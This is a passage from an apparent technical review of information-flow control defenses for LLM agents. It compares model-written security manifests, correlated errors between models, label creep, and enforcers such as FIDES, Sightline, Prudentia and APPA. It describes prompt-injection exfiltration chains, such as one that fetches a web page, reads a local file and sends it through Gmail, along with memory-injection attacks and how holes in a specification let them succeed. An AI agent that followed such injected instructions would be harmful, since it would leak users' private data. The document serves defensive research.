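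The figure also applies to an author picked at random from this group, but a company usually knows who its author is. An author who gets one entry in a thousand wrong has about a 6% chance of leaving a hole among 60 sources, while one who gets three in ten wrong is practically certain to leave one. So an author's own record on tools with known answers is more useful than an average over fifteen models.

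### Whether a second author would catch the mistakes

A company could ask two models to write each entry and allow only the destinations that both of them allow. The catalog would then have a hole only where both models made the same mistake. If each model wrongly allowed the same destination for 8% of sources, independently of the other, both would do so for 0.64%, and the chance of at least one hole among 60 sources would fall from 99% to 32%.

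But different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies. A company that replaces a weak second author with a strong one may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

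Voting doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. At least one model was correct on 98.4%, but voting did not reliably identify which one.

Both studies concern exam-style questions, not manifests, so the amount of overlap may differ. Requiring agreement on manifests also blocks some legitimate work, because the combined entry forbids any destination that either author forgets to list.

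### Fifteen catalogs of real tools

To test the argument without artificial errors, Karunanithi built manifests from the fifteen models' answers about the 114 real tools, which come from the GitHub, PostHog, LaunchDarkly and Sentry servers. He counted a hole wherever a model had allowed restricted data onto the open network. The table shows how many of the fifteen left at least one hole.

| Servers connected | Tools with restricted data | Vulnerable catalogs without the company's rule | Vulnerable catalogs with the rule |
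|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry | 7 | 4 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| LaunchDarkly | 17 | 6 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| GitHub | 26 | 7 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| PostHog | 43 | 7 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| All four | 93 | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

With all four servers connected, the models' manifests blocked an average of 89% of attacks without the rule and 87.5% with it. The average fell even though the rule made holes less common across catalogs, because two small models made most of the mistakes.

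If mistakes were independent, practically all the catalogs with 93 restricted tools would have been vulnerable. The author-effect model predicts 62% without the rule and 31% with it, close to the actual 60% and 40%. Over all 15 combinations of the four servers, its predictions were off by an average of 5 to 6 percentage points, compared with 45 to 62 points if mistakes are assumed to be independent. However, Karunanithi fitted the correlation to the same answers he used to check the predictions. The match supports the way the model relates risk to the number of sources, but doesn't show that it could predict results for new authors.

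The manifests differ much more than the averages suggest. With the rule, nine models wrote manifests that blocked all 93 attacks. The manifests from Claude Fable 5.1 and Llama 3.1 each let one attack through, and Llama 3.2's let 84 through. Catalog vulnerability puts Claude Fable 5.1 and Llama 3.2 in the same category, although a reviewer could fix Claude Fable 5.1's manifest with one correction and would have to rewrite Llama 3.2's.

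The test also counted only some mistakes. Karunanithi entered every restricted tool as a source even if the model had given it a different role, so a wrong role could not make a manifest fail. The test also didn't count permission to email restricted data to colleagues or write it to temporary files. If any excess permission counted as a failure, 14 of the 15 manifests would fail without the rule and 12 with it.

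### Which exits the test tries

A test can reveal a mistake in the specification only if it tries a flow that the specification wrongly allows. Suppose an author correctly forbids sending the salaries to websites but mistakenly allows sending them by email. A tester who sends the data only to web addresses will see the enforcer block every attempt.

Let h be the share of mistakes that open the web. A test limited to web addresses then sees a mistake in each entry with probability ph instead of p, so the share of catalogs in which it reveals a hole is

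1 − (1 − ph)ᴹ.

When the fifteen models labeled the first 28 tools without the organization's rule, most of their excess permissions were for email and files, and h was about 0.08. Karunanithi reproduced this mix in artificial catalogs of 200 tools with an 8% error rate. Testing only web addresses revealed a hole in 30% of the catalogs, and testing email and files as well raised this to 99%. With the mix of mistakes the models made when they had the rule, testing only web addresses revealed a hole in 53% of the catalogs. When none of the mistakes opened the web, the same test revealed no holes, although 99% of those catalogs had one elsewhere.

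Narrow coverage also distorts the attack blocking rate. With h at 0.08, the enforcer would stop about 99.4% of the web attacks, which looks better than 92%, but both figures come from the same manifests.

The same mistake can also let more attacks through in one enforcer than in another. In the test on real tools, when an author answered that restricted data could go onto the network, ChainCaps let it out only to web addresses. Karunanithi translated the same answer for OpenAPPA by labeling the source as public, which also let the data out through email and files. The two enforcers still agreed on which catalogs were vulnerable.

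### What each measure is good for

An attacker can fail to get data out even when a path is open. The attacker has to place an instruction where the agent will read it, the model has to follow it, and the agent has to choose the right tools in the right order. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains from popular MCP tools, each with one tool that reads outside text, one that reads private data and one that sends data out. They tried each chain ten times, with no specification restricting the flows, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most successful chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent it through Gmail, worked eight times, and one chain never worked.

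Which score matters more depends on the attacker. The attack blocking rate is more relevant if the attacker gets one try at a source chosen blindly. In the example, such an attempt would succeed 8% of the time if the model obeyed it. Catalog vulnerability matters more if the attacker can try every source or already knows which entry is wrong. An attacker who could try ten different sources would find at least one exploitable mistake with probability 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, if the mistakes were independent.

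The blocking rate is the better measure for comparing authors and for estimating how much correction a manifest needs. In large catalogs, catalog vulnerability doesn't distinguish low error rates from high ones. In Karunanithi's simulation with 400 tools, every catalog was vulnerable both when 8% of the entries were wrong and when 75% were, while the blocking rate fell from 92% to 25%. But a company deciding whether an agent may handle data that must never leak needs to know whether any attack can get through, and an average over attacks can't show that.

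Neither score counts the legitimate work that a manifest blocks, and Karunanithi's study doesn't measure it separately. A manifest that forbade all data flows would get a perfect result on both, because it would block every attack and leave no catalog vulnerable.

Karunanithi recommends publishing catalog vulnerability together with the number of confidential sources, the kinds of sinks tested and the effective number of decisions. For a company with a single catalog, a list of the sources left open would be more useful than any of these rates, because it would show whether salaries are exposed or only the canteen menu.

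### One central author or many

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on everyone's combined effort from "weakest link" systems, whose reliability depends on whoever makes the least effort. In his economic model, adding people makes the first kind more reliable but the second kind less reliable. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, conclude that software companies should hire fewer, more competent programmers and more testers, because one careless programmer can create a vulnerability, while every tester adds to the chance of finding it.

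The same reasoning favors a single careful author over a separate author for each tool. In Varian's weakest-link case, reliability depends on the person who gains least from it relative to the burden of the effort. A tool provider who loses nothing when a customer's salary data leaks has little reason to write a label carefully.

With an average error rate of 8% and the correlation Karunanithi estimated, a catalog with 60 confidential sources and one author has a hole 35% of the time. If 60 authors each wrote one entry, their error rate would have to be about 0.7%, one eleventh of the 8% rate, for the catalog to have the same risk. Tool providers usually supply several tools each, so if they write the entries, the number of independent decisions may be closer to the number of providers than to the number of tools.

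The advantage of a central author depends on how harm grows with the number of leaks. If one leak is nearly as bad as ten, as it might be for a company that would lose its customers' trust either way, rare holes are better than frequent ones. If the harm grows with every exposed source, a central author with the same error rate has no advantage on average, because the expected number of wrong entries is the same.

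A careless central author is easier to detect. If 14 of 60 entries are wrong, a reviewer who checks ten at random will find at least one mistake about 95% of the time. With five wrong entries the chance is 61%, and with one it is 17%. A spot check will therefore usually reveal a careless author but miss a single mistake by a careful one. To find single mistakes, Karunanithi recommends testing every confidential source against each kind of sink where possible. For 60 sources and three kinds of sink, this takes 180 tests, which a program can repeat whenever the manifest changes. Someone must first tell the program which sources are confidential, without simply copying that information from the manifest under test.

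## Whether lost tasks come from bad specifications or from flow control itself

An enforcer may stop legitimate work because the specification is wrong, as with the naive ChainCaps manifests, under which half of the legitimate tasks failed. But a task can also fail when every entry in the specification is right. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a supplier's delivery note and then pay the March rent, and gives the amount and the landlord's account number in the request. The specification correctly marks the note as untrusted, because the supplier wrote it, and correctly requires a trusted context for payments.

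| Step | Context afterwards | May the agent send money? |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Trusted | Yes |
| read_file returns the delivery note | Untrusted | No |
| The agent writes the summary | Untrusted | No |
| The agent calls send_money for the rent | Untrusted | No, so the rent goes unpaid |

The rent is unrelated to the delivery note, but the enforcer can't rule out that the note influenced the payment, and no later step makes the context trusted again. Researchers call this build-up of restrictive labels "label creep".

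If the user had instead asked the agent to pay a bill in the supplier's file, the label would be justified, because the account number would come from the supplier's text. An enforcer that tracked data perfectly would allow the rent payment but still block the bill payment.

### What FIDES loses under its own rules

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks in a way that helps separate these cases. A task is data-independent if the same sequence of calls solves it whatever the tools return. FIDES can in principle finish all of these tasks because it can keep untrusted text in variables that the planning model never reads. A task is data-dependent if the agent must see a result before choosing the next step. If that result is untrusted and the next step is a payment, the rules forbid the task.

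The table shows task completion for OpenAI's o1 without attacks, averaged over five runs. "Simple tracking" uses the same labels and rules as FIDES but doesn't hide anything in variables.

| Environment | Tasks | Data-independent | No defense | Simple tracking | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 95% | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 20 | 90% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 16 | 56% | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
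| Slack | 21 | 57% | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

In banking and Slack, FIDES completed nearly as many tasks as its rules allow, so a better model could gain little there. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment or update the user's details. Once the agent has read the file, its context is untrusted and the enforcer blocks the payment or update. In the workspace, the rules allow nearly everything, but o1 failed 30% of the tasks even without a defense, so most of the shortfall there comes from the model.

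Across all four environments, FIDES left about 37 of the 97 tasks unfinished with o1 and about 47 with GPT-4o. Costa and colleagues write that most of GPT-4o's failures were intended, but they classify only 20 tasks as data-dependent, so the rules can account for at most 20 of the failures. The others include mistakes by the agent. In one Slack task, the user had named the channel, but the agent listed all channels anyway, which made its context untrusted. In other tasks, it confused the names of variables.

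The classification isn't an exact ceiling, because an agent can complete a forbidden task by luck. One banking task asks the agent to change the password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted transaction descriptions, so the agent judged by the amounts alone, found one suspiciously large, and changed the password while its context was still trusted. The benchmark counted this as a success.

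Simple tracking and FIDES enforce the same specification, but FIDES can also hide text in variables. This raised task completion in Slack from 17.1% to 54.3%, so more than a third of the Slack tasks could be recovered without changing the rules. In travel, hiding text made results worse. Many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as nothing confidential leaks, so the variables brought little benefit and gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

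Kolluri and colleagues later ran FIDES with models newer than GPT-4o and o1, which both date from 2024, and it still lost tasks. With o3-mini, it completed 50.1% of AgentDojo's tasks when no person could approve a blocked call. Kravchenko and colleagues used 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on Bench-Corp, their own benchmark of office workflows. Two configurations built on FIDES's mechanisms completed between 36% and 46% of the tasks, and between 26% and 35% of attacks succeeded. But these configurations' policies couldn't express some of the benchmark's requirements, such as that one step must come before another, so the comparison doesn't separate the limits of the specification from those of the enforcer.

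### Dividing the work among several agents

Giving the untrusted file to a separate agent can limit label creep. Suppose reading the delivery note and paying the rent are part of a longer job with ten tool calls, and the third call reads the note. With a single agent, calls three to ten carry the untrusted label. If a second agent reads the note and shows the user a summary, only that agent's calls carry the label, and the first agent can still pay the rent.

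Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated such arrangements on thousands of random tasks. In their model, an agent that receives labeled data keeps the label for good. They measure the utility loss L of a task τ on an arrangement of agents G as

L(τ, G) = labeled tool calls / all tool calls.

They compare each arrangement with an ideal one, G_min, in which two agents are directly connected if and only if one needs the other's result. The excess loss, L(τ, G) − L(τ, G_min), is the part of the loss that a better arrangement could avoid.

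Much of the excess loss comes from agents that only pass data on. In a star, all data goes through one central agent, which picks up every label it forwards. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of twenty in a task, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for a star, 4 for a hierarchy and 3 for a ring. When every agent could communicate directly with every other, the system did as well as the ideal.

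Across nine arrangements of agents, those with a larger share of the possible connections tended to have lower loss (a rank correlation of −0.96). Those with longer average paths between agents tended to have higher loss (0.87 for tasks with ten sensitive calls). A plausible explanation is that each extra stop adds another context to label, though nine arrangements is a small sample.

Going from five agents to twenty also reduced the loss, because each agent's context held less. But more agents means more connections to monitor. Fully connecting five agents takes 10 connections, while fully connecting twenty takes 190. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents reduced the loss in every arrangement. A company could, for example, give all the tools that read financial data to one dedicated agent.

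Even the ideal arrangement had labeled calls, because some steps need the labeled data. If a bill contains the only copy of the account number, the payment depends on untrusted text whichever agent makes it. Better design can prevent labels from spreading to unrelated work, but it can't remove a label that correctly applies. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification.

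Their results don't directly measure lost tasks, because the simulation contains no language model and a labeled call isn't necessarily blocked. A labeled web search may be harmless, but blocking one payment can make a whole task fail.

### Removing labels that the data doesn't justify

An enforcer could also track more precisely which inputs influenced the model's output. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, do this by reading the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes as the model processes later ones. Their program works in three steps:

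1. It runs the recorded input and output through the model once and measures how much attention the output paid to each input.
2. A small classifier, trained on labeled examples, judges whether the model used the input or only read it.
3. The program sets its threshold on further examples so that it misses no more than a chosen share of the real flows on average.

A simpler test would be to remove an input and see whether the output changes. It fails when the same information appears twice, because the model can use the other copy.

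Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on 120 tool-call turns from a Qwen3-8B agent under attack in AgentDojo. It removed 50.0% of the label creep, which they define as labels from inputs that didn't affect the call, while the next best method removed 38.3%. Sightline missed 3.9% of the real flows, averaged over episodes, but a policy that blocks consequential calls with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 attack calls.

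The test included only 34 attack calls, so the true share that gets through could be as high as 8%. The attacks were also recordings, so the attackers couldn't adapt to Sightline. Its limit on missed flows holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and attackers have good reason to make theirs different. The test also counted labels, not completed tasks, so it doesn't show how many payments like the rent would go through. Sightline should keep the label on the bill payment, because the untrusted text does determine that call.

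Starting each task with a clean context is cruder but needs no analysis of the model, and it cut ChainCaps' false blocks on difficult benign scenarios from 45% to 20%. It helps only when the agent reads the delivery note and pays the rent in separate tasks.

### Planning with the rules in view

Kolluri and colleagues argue that many blocks happen because the planning model isn't given the rules. Their agent, Prudentia, uses the labels and rules from FIDES but shows them to the model. Before reading a hidden text, the agent must also state why it needs to read it and which calls will follow.

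They measure how many tasks an agent completes with a limited number of human approvals. If vᵢ is the number of calls in task i that break the rules and therefore need approval, then

TCR@k = (completed tasks with vᵢ ≤ k) / (all tasks).

TCR@0 counts only the tasks that an agent completes without any approval. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared a defended agent's TCR@0 with the completion rate of an undefended agent that never had to ask for approval. This comparison overstates how many tasks flow control would stop agents from completing without approval at a company whose agents already ask before consequential actions.

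| Agent, using o3-mini | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Simple tracking | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Prudentia's 9-point lead over FIDES came from better planning under the same rules. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of the tasks and needed an average of 19.2 approvals for the whole benchmark, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed 36.8.

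The approval counts include only successful tasks and assume that people approve every legitimate call. The claim that no attack succeeds also assumes that people refuse every malicious call. People in Yan's experiment approved many overreaching actions, so an agent that asks for fewer approvals also gives people fewer chances to make a mistake.

### Recovering after a block

Some agents respond to a block by reading more and trying again. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that this can't work when the label is the problem, because reading more never makes the context's label less restrictive. Their enforcer, APPA, therefore tells the agent which ways out the specification provides:

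- The agent can first complete a required step, such as logging that the legal department has been informed.
- An authority, which may be a person or a program, can approve that one call.
- An approved program can transform the data, for example by removing personal details.
- A temporary copy of the agent, called a child branch, can read the restrictive data in a context of its own.

In one Bench-Corp task, the agent has to confirm that an employee's confidential record is on file and then email everyone a fixed sentence about a routine update. If the main agent reads the record itself, its context becomes confidential and the enforcer blocks the email. A branch can avoid this by reading the record and returning only a yes or no, so the specification can allow the main agent to send the email.

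With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of the Bench-Corp runs. The completion rate fell to 56.5% without child branches and to 35.0% without the suggested ways out. No attack succeeded in any of these setups, so the stricter versions completed fewer runs with no measured gain in security. Across the models tested, agents with enforcement switched off completed 90.0% to 92.5% of runs, only a few points more than APPA, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks on them succeeded.

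These results show that flow control need not prevent an agent from completing many tasks when the specification fits the work. But Kravchenko and colleagues designed the 20 tasks to exercise APPA's mechanisms, and real work may offer fewer permitted ways to complete a task.

On AgentThreatBench, a benchmark that other people wrote, APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the runs. It did worst on tasks involving the agent's memory, completing 71 of 150 runs under ordinary instructions. One FIDES configuration completed all 150 because its policy didn't check what flowed from memory to the user. Because of the same missing check, 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded against that configuration when the researchers encouraged the agents to follow instructions embedded in data.

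### Exceptions are also rules

Each of these remedies requires someone to decide when a label may be dropped or ignored. That decision becomes part of the specification, even if nobody writes it in the manifest.

| Remedy | What someone has to decide | How a mistake could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| More precise tracking | How many real flows the program may miss | The examples used to set the threshold don't resemble the agent's work, so too many labels disappear |
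| Reset between tasks | Where one task ends and the next begins | The agent's saved notes carry salary data into the new task without a label |
| Endorsement of untrusted data | Who may declare which data trusted | A user endorses a long email without noticing an instruction near the end |
| Approval of one call | Which authority may approve what | A language model acting as the authority approves a payment to an altered account |
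| Transformation | Which data the program makes safe to release | The program removes names from the salary table but leaves the job titles |
| Fixed answers from a branch | Which answers are possible and whether to trust them | The attacker's account number has the right format |

An exception can be harder to write than an ordinary entry, as the job titles show. An author only has to know what the salary table contains to mark it as confidential, but has to think of everything that could identify someone before approving a program that makes the table anonymous. If a company has only one finance director, leaving job titles in the table reveals that person's pay.

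APPA limits the damage in several ways. An approval applies to one exact call and doesn't change any labels. When a program assigns labels to unlabeled data, APPA limits how permissive those labels can be. But Kravchenko and colleagues' proof that such programs can't weaken protection assumes that each label is at least as strict as the correct one. They warn that mistakes in authorities or transformations can create false assurance.

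Each exception also gives the author another chance to leave a hole in the specification, even if every source and sink has the right entry. By Karunanithi's formula, if five independent exceptions each have an 8% chance of being wrong, there is about a 34% chance that at least one is.

### What a better author could recover

How many lost tasks a better specification could recover depends on how good the current one is. In the ChainCaps comparison, it could recover all of them, since the expert manifests lost no tasks. When a strong model adjusted the rules for ROPE, a better specification could have recovered very few, since overly strict rules explained only three of the 96 harmless tasks that failed after a block.

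To separate the causes, researchers could run the same tasks without an enforcer, with the specification under test, and with an independently agreed reference specification. If the completion rates are A, S and R, the total loss is

A − S = (R − S) + (A − R).

A better specification can recover R − S. The remaining loss, A − R, comes from enforcing even a good specification. If we take Costa and colleagues' rules as the reference, this loss is 96.2 − 56.2 = 40 points in banking with o1, but only 5.5 points in the workspace.

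That loss still includes both tasks that the rules forbid and tasks that the model handles badly. To tell them apart, the researchers could search for a sequence of calls that completes the task and run it through the enforcer without a model. A better planner could complete the task if the enforcer accepts the sequence, but no planner can if the enforcer rejects every sequence that would work. The researchers would also have to run attacks against the reference specification, because one that lets any file supply an account number would allow every bill payment, including those to the attacker.

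The agent may still be able to make a bill payment that fails this test if the company changes more than the rules. The company could give the agent a register of its suppliers' verified account numbers. The agent could then take the account number from the register and use the bill only to identify the supplier and the amount.
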